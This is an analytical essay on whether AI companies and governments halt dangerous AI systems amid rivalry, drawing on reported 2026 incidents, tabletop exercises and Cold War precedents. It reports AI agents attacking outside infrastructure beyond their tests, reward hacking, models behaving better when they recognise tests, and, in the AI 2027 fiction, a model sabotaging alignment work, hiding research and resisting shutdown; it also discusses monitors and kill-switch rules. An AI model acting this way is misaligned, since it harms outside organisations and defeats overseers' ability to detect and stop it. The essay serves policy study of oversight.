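OpenAI interrupted frontier training twice in three months without waiting for its competitors, so rivalry does not always prevent a stop. But these stops sacrificed little. In the earlier example of a developer with a six-month lead, a two-week stop loses 1 unit, which puts the fixed-cost threshold at 2 percent. By late July OpenAI was close to certain that its prototype would break rules to get a result. A company would have stopped it whether it required 2 percent confidence or 90 percent, so we can learn little from the decision about how much evidence OpenAI requires.

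The averted share was also unusually high. Stopping OpenAI's agents was certain to end the harm they were doing, for which the company could expect to be blamed, even if a competitor's model might one day cause a similar disaster. The argument that a rival will do the same damage anyway has little force in a case like this, but much more against a long pause meant to prevent some future loss of control.

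GPT-5.6 Sol is a better test because withdrawing it would have been expensive. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits against Hugging Face and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. OpenAI later built simulated tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving their task. Sol, run without its usual safeguards, attempted an attack in 56 percent of these tests. OpenAI locked away the prototype but kept selling Sol.

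Safety concerns could reasonably justify treating the prototype and Sol differently. The prototype was responsible for most of the attack, and customers use Sol with protections that the evaluation lacked. OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym. Restricting a system can be the right choice when the restrictions work. Yet the decision also fits the thesis that companies require more evidence to stop a system when they would lose more by stopping it, because OpenAI gave up the prototype entirely, which earned no revenue, but relied on safeguards for Sol, which did.

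The July stop became much larger because the harm extended to an outside company. On July 19, responders were already closing down the evaluation because of what the agents had done inside OpenAI's own network. After the discovery about Hugging Face, OpenAI took wider measures, including locking away the weights and pausing training. It could hardly have kept the matter quiet by then, since Hugging Face had announced the break-in and found one of OpenAI's internal addresses while investigating it.

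Two later decisions did not depend on outside harm in the same way. The company slowed Astra because of test results, as its framework required, although the danger was the model's skill and not evidence that it had the wrong aims. In September, OpenAI halted training after only a brief lapse in containment. Its evidence threshold might have fallen, or the July attack might equally have made the company more suspicious of its models, so that weaker evidence was enough to meet the same threshold. The revelations about government websites had also made continuing politically harder.

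### Other reasons to pause

Besides its safety benefits, being first to slow down let OpenAI present itself as responsible before Congress decided what to require. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story reposted by the office of US congressman Ted Lieu, reports that lawmakers were stepping up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Safety experts had signed a public letter calling for countries to coordinate the pace of AI development. OpenAI described its two-week pause as "pacing model development", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that companies and countries needed tools for coordinating such pauses.

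OpenAI also had engineering reasons to stop. Agents had compromised the systems it used to train and test models, and the company would have had to repair those systems even if it cared nothing about alignment. Agents that cheat also spoil the results of training and testing. The prototype developed some of its habits because training had rewarded it for cheating, and fixing that should produce a model that does more of what customers ask.

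Forlini notes that OpenAI called the new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". These other benefits offset some of the losses from the pause. The pause may still have been sincere, but it is weaker evidence that a company would stop when stopping brought only losses.

The pause apparently improved safety somewhat. Astra never tried to attack the infrastructure in tests where Sol did so 56 percent of the time. OpenAI attributes the improvement to several long-running projects, so the pause explains only part of it, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. After those results appeared, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Wallstreetcn. By then, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity involving its agents.

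### Other companies and their staff

OpenAI's competitors had similar problems. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to systems during testing. Someone had mistakenly given them internet access, so they had not escaped from isolation. The story on Lieu's website describes a Meta model that hacked a third party after an outside testing company misconfigured its environment.

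Incidents at three companies in one summer suggest a common fault. OpenAI says that all current frontier models engage in *reward hacking*, or earning a reward by unintended means, and its investigation identified this as a main cause of the attack. If the fault is shared, the case for one company stopping alone is weaker and the case for companies stopping together is stronger. But as the Axios headline implies, OpenAI was the first to stop, and no other company stopped with it.

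OpenAI's disclosure influenced Anthropic, since the attack was one of Amodei's two reasons for wanting the industry to slow down. Anthropic could believe the warning partly because Hugging Face had independently reported the damage. A developer that had noticed only the message board in May would have found it harder to persuade anyone.

By late autumn, some of the people building these systems doubted that short pauses were enough. Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI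 responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

Reported fears are weaker evidence than a documented attack, because employees have seen different things and those who speak to journalists may not be typical. But these employees know about systems that outsiders cannot examine. A delayed release is a poor measure of whether a company has stopped. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, which would protect the public from some misuse but let the company keep using the models for research, where a misaligned system could do great damage. The model that led the attack on Hugging Face was for internal use only, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

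### From one company to two governments

OpenAI's pauses are evidence that a developer can interrupt its most advanced training within days and restart it within weeks. They are much weaker evidence about what the United States or China would do. OpenAI kept selling its products and risked falling only a few weeks behind companies subject to the same courts and public opinion. A government that withdrew a system its armed forces relied on would weaken its defences immediately, and it could not assume that a foreign rival would respond to a disclosed fault with caution.

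Governments would also be slow to recognise the problem, and their delay would probably be worse. OpenAI owned the models and the computers and could read the agents' messages, yet it needed nearly eight weeks to understand what its staff had first noticed in May. A government would usually depend on what a company chose to report, and a rival government would have even less information.

Verifying a joint stop would also be harder. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that every workload using the prototype's family of models was shut down. Six days later they found another version still running, with little traffic, and shut it down. They had full access and good reason to find it, while foreign inspectors would be looking for the same kind of overlooked copy in a country that might not want them to succeed.

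The American government did not treat the pauses as an example to follow either. Hours after OpenAI announced the second pause, Condon reported that President Trump had ruled out "putting on brakes" because the United States was "leading China by a lot". Trump wanted to protect that lead by not slowing down, whereas Amodei wanted to give up some of it for the sake of caution.

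## Whether governments stop dangerous systems during a rivalry

Trump was reacting to a pause that a company had already chosen. As far as the public record shows, no government has had to decide whether to stop a frontier AI system that looked misaligned while a foreign rival kept its own running. The closest case is the June 2026 order against Anthropic's two most capable models, which came three days after their launch, according to Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Officials barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company complied by switching the models off for everyone. *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that Anthropic objected, saying the flaw was minor and competing models such as GPT-5.5 shared it.

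The government stopped Anthropic's models even though, if Anthropic was right, this averted little of the harm. But officials feared misuse rather than misalignment, and the stop was brief. Other American models stayed in service, so the country gave up little of its lead over China. Evidence about stops that would put a country at a greater disadvantage has to come from exercises in which people play officials, and from dangerous military systems that governments gave up during the Cold War.

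### Crisis exercises with officials

Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, describe four runs of a two-hour RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. The 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials, acted as the US president's senior security advisers. They first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and that nobody knew who was behind it. In the second turn, set a week later, they got confirmation that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread around the world and begun taking over factories.

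Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and cut critical infrastructure off from attack, though players doubted that the government could. Because they did not know whether more attacks were coming, they tended to favour aggressive preventive measures, even disruptive ones. They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised.

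Other decisions depended on whether China was involved. If China had launched the attack, players considered it an act of war and wanted to prevent further Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks. They could not do both, so identifying the attacker became the central problem. A suspect system could raise a similar doubt, since a foreign intelligence service might have tampered with it.

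The rivalry continued even after the players knew that AI agents were to blame. They asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the crisis, and for a back channel to Beijing. In every run, some players wanted a plan for continuing AI research during the attack because they expected to need AI to defend against AI.

These players had overwhelming evidence, and the harm had already begun. Nobody asked them to switch off an American system that was still doing useful work while China's kept running, so the exercise shows little about how much evidence they would have needed to do so. When RAND's players instead faced a Chinese national drive to build advanced AI, they often favoured more American investment, according to a companion report also titled *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025).

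*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials came closer to facing the choice of giving up a valued system. In sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members whose government had publicly backed and funded a fictional model, FlowGPT. Criminals were using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. Acting against its developer meant admitting a failure of oversight and damaging a strategic asset. The players could not reliably assess the model themselves and had to depend on what the developer told them.

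In the second turn, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Restricting FlowGPT would no longer keep the capability away from criminals, so it would prevent a much smaller share of the harm than in the first turn. Players also spent time debating whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis. The exercise concerned misuse, but a cabinet facing a misaligned national model would have the same political reasons to hesitate and would depend just as much on the model's developer.

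### A game in which no team waited

In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, players must choose whether to hold back a dangerous system during a race. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. Usually, two teams represent the American and Chinese governments and two represent technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and divide their research effort, and they can keep either secret. The most advanced AI in the game could change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe.

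In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the deploying team the option of waiting, but no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. Many of the players already knew about AI safety, and those playing companies had often spent much of the game urging others to take it seriously. If the games were independent trials, zero such delays in about 40 games would suggest that fewer than 8 percent of such groups would wait.

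Some teams did pause earlier, before anyone had reached human-level AI, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this often prevented a catastrophe. The difference in timing fits the decision model, because a team can still catch up after a pause early in a race, but near the end it may expect even a short delay to decide the winner.

Rivals gave the leader further reasons to hurry. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to prevent the leader from finishing. Agreements to slow down or develop AI jointly were rare. When teams reached one, the facilitator secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity chose to cheat. Cheating was harder when the players had put more work into verification.

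The game's design may account for part of this behaviour. Teams have victory conditions, and the most advanced AI often arrives on the final turn, so a team that waits may have no later turn to benefit from it. Players also lose nothing real by gambling with humanity's survival. Most groups were students, trainees, researchers or think-tank staff, and only four groups came from AI companies. The facilitators had helped to design the game, ruled on the players' actions and later wrote the study from their own recollections, with completed record forms for 17 of the 43 games. It is still striking that no team delayed at the last minute, because the facilitators kept offering a delay to people who had reason to take it.

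### A fictional committee votes both ways

*AI 2027*, a work of fiction, describes the dilemma in more detail than any of the exercises. Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people to write it. They wanted to predict the course of AI development, but their characters' choices are illustrations, not evidence of what a real committee would do.

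In the story, a company called OpenBrain leads the race with Agent-4, a system that does most of the company's research. Researchers find that Agent-4 performs better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal workings also suggest that it often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its task gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, but together they form a worrying pattern.

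OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and return to its predecessor. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is only two months behind. After a whistleblower tells the press, the government sets up a joint committee with the company. The committee hears arguments for stopping all internal use of Agent-4 and the objection that this would give up the American lead.

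The story then has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but leave the fault, and Agent-4 builds a successor loyal to itself. In 2030, the AI systems kill almost everyone. In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' fear of misalignment. The evidence and the rival's position are the same in both endings, so the outcome depends on how two members vote.

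Even the cautious committee only partially stops Agent-4 at first. It cuts off the shared memory that lets the copies coordinate and brings in dozens of outside researchers. They question isolated copies, which contradict one another about their earlier work, and discover that Agent-4 has been hiding research it planned to use to align its successor to itself. The partial stop thus gives the committee the evidence it lacked, and that evidence persuades the leaders to shut Agent-4 down.

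OpenBrain loses its lead mainly because it has to replace Agent-4 with a weaker system. Agent-4 could speed up research 70-fold, but the first safer model speeds it up only 20-fold. By December, DeepCent has caught up. The United States compensates by combining the computing power of its leading companies, which gives OpenBrain five times as much as DeepCent. A government without extra computing power to draw on would find the same vote much harder to defend.

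The investigation also goes unusually well, and the suspect system does not resist it. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, describes a harder situation, in which OpenBrain has two strong American competitors only a month behind and a misaligned system may resist shutdown.

### Nuclear bombers in the air

During the Cold War, governments had to decide whether to keep dangerous systems running while their security was at stake. For much of the 1960s, the US Air Force kept some B-52 bombers in the air with nuclear weapons on board, so that a surprise attack could not destroy all its bombers on the ground. On January 21, 1968, one of these planes caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule Air Base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in its hydrogen bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.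 The Air Force quickly took nuclear weapons off these flights and ended the continuous airborne alert.

Officials had known about the danger for years. In 1961, a B-52 had broken up over North Carolina with two hydrogen bombs on board. In January 1966, another had collided with its refuelling plane over Palomares in Spain, contaminating farmland with plutonium. That year, Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, proposed cutting the flights, partly because missiles and early-warning radar had made them less necessary. Military commanders objected, and they and McNamara compromised on four bombers a day.

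By 1968 the United States had about a thousand long-range Minuteman missiles, a fleet of missile submarines, and other bombers ready to take off from runways, so it lost little by giving up the flights. The averted share was also close to 1, because the accidents involved American aircraft, and grounding them removed that danger whatever the Soviet Union did. American officials did not need to monitor Soviet behaviour or persuade Moscow to make a matching concession.

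Even with these advantages, the flights continued for two years after Palomares. The halt was also easy to reverse. In October 1969, President Nixon briefly and secretly resumed flights of nuclear-armed B-52s, hoping to pressure Moscow over the Vietnam War.

### Biological weapons

A month later, on November 25, 1969, Nixon renounced biological weapons. The United States would destroy its stocks and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. This went further than grounding the bombers, because it ended an entire weapons programme.

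The American decision to give up biological weapons followed a policy review, not an accident with one. Public concern had been growing, especially after thousands of sheep died in 1968 near an army site in Utah that tested nerve gas, a chemical weapon. American trials had suggested that biological weapons could infect people over large areas. But the weapons acted slowly, depended on the weather and were hard to control, and nuclear weapons already deterred an attack. Officials also worried that American research would show poorer countries how to make cheap weapons of mass destruction. The military still saw some value in biological weapons, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some capability.

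American intelligence agencies knew little about the Soviet programme, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly expanded its programme, which Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Soviet scientists later said they had assumed the American renunciation of biological weapons was a trick. Nixon's example therefore failed to restrain the main rival, although it helped bring about a treaty that most countries joined.

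In the decision model's terms, the American decision to stop did little to reduce the danger from Soviet germ weapons, but its strategic cost was also very low. With invented figures of C = 1, L = 100 and an averted share of 0.1, the fixed-cost threshold is 10 percent. A government can accept a low averted share, and even a rival that cheats, if it has another way to deter that rival.

### The pause in nuclear testing

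Nuclear testing was harder to give up because both sides considered it important for building better weapons. The evidence of harm was strong. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific exposed Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radioactive fallout, and by the late 1950s scientists were finding traces of fallout in milk and children's teeth.

The Soviet Union announced a halt to its nuclear testing in March 1958, just after finishing a series of tests. The United States and Britain completed their own tests and offered to stop for a year once negotiations began on October 31. After two more Soviet tests in early November, all three countries refrained from testing for almost three years without a treaty or inspectors.

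Existing weapons stayed in service throughout the moratorium. Laboratories continued to design warheads, and American scientists ran very small secret experiments to find out whether some warheads could explode by accident. The moratorium was therefore more like pausing the training of new AI models than withdrawing one already in use.

Each side could detect large explosions in the atmosphere, but small underground tests were much harder to identify. American scientists calculated that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge underground cavity. The United States also couldn't be sure of detecting preparations to resume testing. France, which was not part of the arrangement, tested its first bomb in February 1960. Relations between Washington and Moscow worsened after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane that May.

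At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and on September 1 it set off the first explosion. It carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States resumed underground testing two weeks after the first Soviet test but did not resume atmospheric tests until April 1962. President Kennedy said the country would never again offer a moratorium without inspections.

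In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union reached a narrower agreement, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space but left underground testing legal. Each side could monitor the banned tests from outside the other's territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff supported the treaty on condition that the United States stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests. This readiness limited how much the United States could lose if the Soviet Union broke the agreement.

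### Conditions for giving up a system

| | Airborne alert, 1968 | Biological weapons, 1969 | Nuclear testing, 1958–61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a substitute exist? | Yes: missiles, submarines and bombers on the ground | Yes: nuclear weapons as a deterrent | Only partly: existing weapons and laboratory work |
| Did the military value it? | Yes, though less than before | Somewhat | Highly |
| Could the rival's conduct be seen? | It hardly mattered | Very poorly | Large tests, but not small ones or preparations |
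| What prompted the stop? | A crash, after earlier ones | A policy review and public concern | Fallout and public pressure |
| Did the stop last? | Yes, apart from a brief revival in 1969 | In the United States, but not in the Soviet Union | Almost three years |

The United States stopped using a dangerous system without waiting for its rival when it had a good substitute. It had only a partial substitute for nuclear testing, so it wanted its rival to stop too. The ability to monitor the rival mattered mainly in that case. Strong evidence of danger was not enough to make the United States stop, since the bomber flights continued after several crashes and testing resumed despite the known effects of fallout.

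These examples are all cases in which a government stopped a dangerous system, so they cannot show how often governments do so. Many other risky practices continued throughout the rivalry. For example, the United States kept nuclear-armed bombers on the ground, ready for rapid take-off, until 1991.

### Where AI differs

An older AI model is a poorer substitute for a suspended one than missiles and submarines were for grounded bombers. Relying on the older model slows a country's research for as long as the stop lasts, whereas American missiles did not become less effective while the bombers were grounded. The older model may also have the same fault as the newer one, while submarines did not share the bombers' risk of crashing.

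How much harm a government averts by stopping its own system depends on the kind of danger. If an AI agent is breaking into other companies' computers, its owner can end that particular harm by stopping it, just as a country can prevent its own bombers from crashing by grounding them. Loss of control to a very capable system is more like nuclear fallout, since it could harm people everywhere whichever country caused it. The closest precedent for that kind of danger is the nuclear testing moratorium.

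Cold War officials also had clearer evidence. Plutonium on the ice proved that an accident had happened, and scientists could measure fallout in milk. A government with a suspect AI system may have only a few odd test results, and the developer may be the only one able to interpret them. A misaligned AI system might also behave better during an inspection, which no Cold War weapon could do.

Whether a substitute is available is the condition a government has the most power to change before a crisis. It could keep an older system ready that was trained by a different method and so would be less likely to share the same fault. It could also avoid giving any model a task that nothing else can do. These preparations would make it less damaging to withdraw a system from military or public use, though they would not make up for research time lost to a rival.

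## Whether stopping rules fixed in advance can hold

A government or company can also prepare for a crisis by deciding in advance what evidence will make it stop. The *commitment problem* is that it may not keep to that decision. A threshold that looked sensible when the rival was far behind looks too low once there is a warning and stopping would put the lead at risk, and the people bound by the rule often have the power to rewrite it. A government that vows never to pay ransoms has the same problem. The vow discourages kidnappers, but once they hold a hostage, paying looks better than refusing.

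In the earlier example of a developer with a six-month lead, a three-month stop loses the developer 6 units, and the fixed-cost threshold is 12 percent. Suppose its rule is to stop for three months after any alarm from the test described earlier, which raises its suspicion from 2 to 29 percent. When an alarm comes, the rival is only two months behind. A stop would then lose the developer 36 units, and the threshold has risen to 72 percent. Following the rule would lose 21.5 more units, on average, than running the system.

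A developer that changes the rule at this point could be acting in good faith, since the rival really has caught up. But a rule that the developer drops whenever stopping would mean a large loss adds nothing to its judgement on the day. Keeping the rule can be worthwhile because alarms are rare. This test raises one 5.5 percent of the time, so a developer making the promise expects to lose about 1.2 units, even if the rival is sure to close the gap. The promise might be worth more than that if it persuaded the rival to make a matching one, or if staff searched harder for faults because they expected someone to act on them.

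Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, while OpenAI followed its rule and then began changing it. OpenAI's safety framework committed it to pause development at the "Critical" level, as Forlini reports, and in August 2026 it did pause some work on Astra. Eleven days after announcing that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI said it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Most of the text dates from December 2023, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that the company thinks it no longer fits the systems it is building. The new version may be stricter, but when a company rewrites a rule just after it has forced a pause, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the company is updating the rule or backing away from it.

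Without a rule fixed in advance, whoever receives a warning decides whether to act on it. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the attack, worried about poor monitoring of new models during tests. Executives told them the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The *Times* saw the employees' messages, but the claim that OpenAI added no safeguards comes from the employees. The exchange makes commercial haste a more likely reason for the missing monitors than OpenAI's account suggests.

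### Who decides when an alarm sounds

A binding rule makes a warning useful again because the developer then has to act on it. In the earlier example, the developer had a 10 percent prior and counted only half of the harm as its own. The test was worth nothing to the developer and 3.4 to the public. If a rule obliges the developer to stop after an alarm, the public gets the 3.4, while the developer loses about 0.6 by its own reckoning. It would not adopt such a rule voluntarily, so someone else would have to impose it. The rule also has to reflect how much the public loses from stopping. If the public lost 80 units from stopping instead of 40, the same rule would leave it 1.3 worse off.

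Rules can keep the decision to stop away from people under pressure by triggering the stop automatically, giving the decision to an outsider, or making those who want to continue prove that they safely can.

Simply allowing people to stop a system may achieve little. Perez describes a man who fell on an escalator near Boston in February 2026 and caught his shirt in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Perez also used two language models to classify 1,213 incidents of harm from AI, and found no stop in about 80 percent of them. With AI agents, people mostly lacked the technical means to stop them, so legal authority alone would not have helped.

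### Pause unless the alarm is false

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set its monitors to page researchers and security engineers when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The threshold for pausing a system depends on what responders must be sure of, and how sure they must be. If they must be 95 percent sure that an alert is false to keep the system running, they will pause it whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 5 percent. If they must instead be 95 percent sure that the alert is real before pausing, the threshold is 95 percent.

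Lowering the threshold this way produces more needless pauses. The table assumes 1,000 severe alerts, 100 of them real. It also assumes that in half an hour responders can confirm 40 percent of the real alerts and clear 60 percent of the false ones, without ever mistaking one for the other.

| Rule | Real alerts that lead to a pause | Needless pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Pause only if responders confirm the alert | 40 | 0 |
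| Pause unless responders clear the alert | 100 | 360 |
| Pause automatically on every alert | 100 | 900 |

An alert that is still unresolved after 30 minutes has about a 14 percent chance of being real. Compared with waiting for confirmation, OpenAI's rule catches 60 more real problems but causes 360 needless pauses. Under the fixed-cost rule, pausing is worthwhile if it does less than about a seventh of the harm it prevents when the alert is real. Halting one test for a few hours should easily meet that condition, but withdrawing a product like GPT-5.6 Sol might not. OpenAI's rule is therefore likely to hold in the cases it was written for, but it is a poor guide to whether the company would stop a system it depends on.

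The new rule also leaves room for error and evasion. On June 27 responders traced suspicious network scanning to a hacking test, which gave them a ready innocent explanation. Under the new rule, they might have cleared the alert for the same reason. If pauses become a nuisance, managers can also keep the rule but classify fewer alerts as "most severe".

Slow response is another weakness. OpenAI's newest monitoring aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, according to The Next Web, so agents could act for an hour before anyone paused them. OpenAI eventually wants shutdown to be fully autonomous for severe problems. That would remove the delay, but people could no longer clear false alerts first. Without that check, needless pauses in the table rise from 360 to 900 unless the monitors improve.

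An automatic stop can do harm if it triggers when nothing is wrong. Perez notes that pressing an escalator's stop button without cause can injure riders, and abruptly shutting down an AI system that runs part of a hospital could be far worse. A rival that knew what triggered the stop might set it off deliberately.

Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry too much about stopping AI too much, because doing so would cause far less harm than failing to stop a dangerous system, and society would be unlikely to forget to restart something so useful. The argument is strong for a pause of hours or days but weaker for a long pause during a rivalry, because the rival may pull ahead before the restart.

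### Evaluators inside the company

*Embedded evaluators* are outside researchers who have roughly the same access as an employee to a developer's systems, staff and documents. Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which began much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also tamper with its successor long before any customer used it.

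Anthropic began giving METR this access in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access.

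Embedded evaluators can make a warning harder to ignore, but they have no power to stop anything, and the company still sets the threshold for stopping. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions about development. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and clear ways to escalate concerns. Escalation could connect evaluators to a stopping rule, for example if unresolved warnings went directly to the board or a regulator.

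Companies can pressure evaluators even without paying them. Donations fund METR, but companies give it model access and computing credits, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR also needs companies to keep inviting it in. A legal right of access would reduce this dependence, since a company could not shut out an evaluator for publishing unfavorable findings.

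An evaluator that works at two rival companies might also discover whether their systems share a fault. If confidentiality agreements let the evaluator disclose this, it would help a developer decide whether to stop alone.

### Evidence that would help a rival

Rivalry limits what evaluators can publish even when they have good access. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks and let the evaluators interview employees. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying these confidential details might help its competitors move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know what kinds of evidence are missing.

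The reason for withholding the evidence is credible, because details of how AI speeds up Anthropic's research could show competitors how to do the same. But readers cannot check how METR got from the evidence to its conclusions, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control, and argues that they cannot develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement.

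The difference between public and private evidence can matter near a threshold. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it considered a factor above 2 plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

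These reports concern the speed of research, but evidence that a system is misaligned could be just as sensitive if it revealed how the developer trained the system. Suppose an evaluator sees evidence that is 20 times as likely if the system is misaligned as if it is not, and so raises the probability of misalignment from 2 to 29 percent. An official who sees only the evaluator's conclusion might treat it as only 3 times as likely, and reach 6 percent. If the official would stop the system at 20 percent, secrecy prevents a stop that the full evidence would justify. Showing officials the evidence in confidence would help, though a foreign rival would remain unconvinced.

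### Government power to block a system

In November Amodei proposed letting governments block the release of a frontier model, or its internal training or use, if it posed an unacceptable risk. A well-defined administrative process would guard against arbitrary, secretive decisions. Lifland supports the power but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing these risks is so immature. He would still rather have governments decide than let companies weigh the risks of their own work.

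Existing law provides little power to enforce a stop. Perez examined 40 AI laws, standards and other instruments from the United States, Europe and Asia, and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. An American executive order of June 2026 states that it does not authorise mandatory approval of new models. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 that month at the government's request, but did so voluntarily and under protest. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that even Europe's rules may not cover a model that a company uses only internally, such as the prototype behind the Hugging Face attack.

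### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, 2026, according to an announcement from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The bill would require large AI companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their systems down. If the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the Secretary could order proportionate action, from suspending some users to a full shutdown.

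A company ordered to stop its system would have to preserve the weights. It could appeal, but the order would stay in force during the appeal. Disobeying could bring fines of up to $20 million a day, which might be less than a company with billions in quarterly revenue would lose by stopping.

The bill sets no probability of misalignment at which the government may act. An incident must already have happened, so a 29 percent suspicion would not be enough. But the definition of an incident is broad. It includes interference with a shutdown, concealment from a monitor, and unintended behaviour that causes 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. It also includes any case in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Read literally, this could cover a coding agent that cheats on a task.

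The bill would probably not have covered the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. It applies to companies that offer a system to outsiders and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year, and OpenAI never sold the prototype. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, but lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion applies to an attack that began in a test and spread well beyond it. Even a new commercial model might be exempt at first because it had no revenue the year before. The Secretary could widen the definitions of covered companies and systems by regulation.

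Under the bill, the Secretary "may" order a stop but never has to. The bill would also exempt information that companies submit under it from public-records laws, which could make them more willing to share sensitive evidence.

The U.S. House of Representatives published the bill, H.R. 9917, as introduced. Perez found that, as of October 4, Congress had enacted no federal system for stopping AI. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one if it doesn't pass by early January 2027.

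### Compute caps instead of safety evidence

Another approach would require a company to persuade outside auditors that a model was safe before deploying it, and to halt development until it had answered their concerns. Westover expects this to fail because nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgements that lack a principled basis while facing great pressure to let development continue, and companies might end up with official approval for dangerous models.

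Westover also thinks such a rule would make companies less willing to run tests in which a model might misbehave. It would not deal with theft either, since a foreign government could steal a model that auditors had judged too dangerous to deploy. A promise to stop later is hard for others to believe, whereas slowing down now shows that a company is serious. Auditors could also be too strict, and the pause could then last long enough for an adversary to build powerful AI first.

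The AI Futures Project would instead cap the share of computing power that companies spend on making their models more capable. Larsen and Dean propose that companies log every computing job, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, and that an independent auditor check them. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its computing power and uses most of the freed computing power to serve customers.

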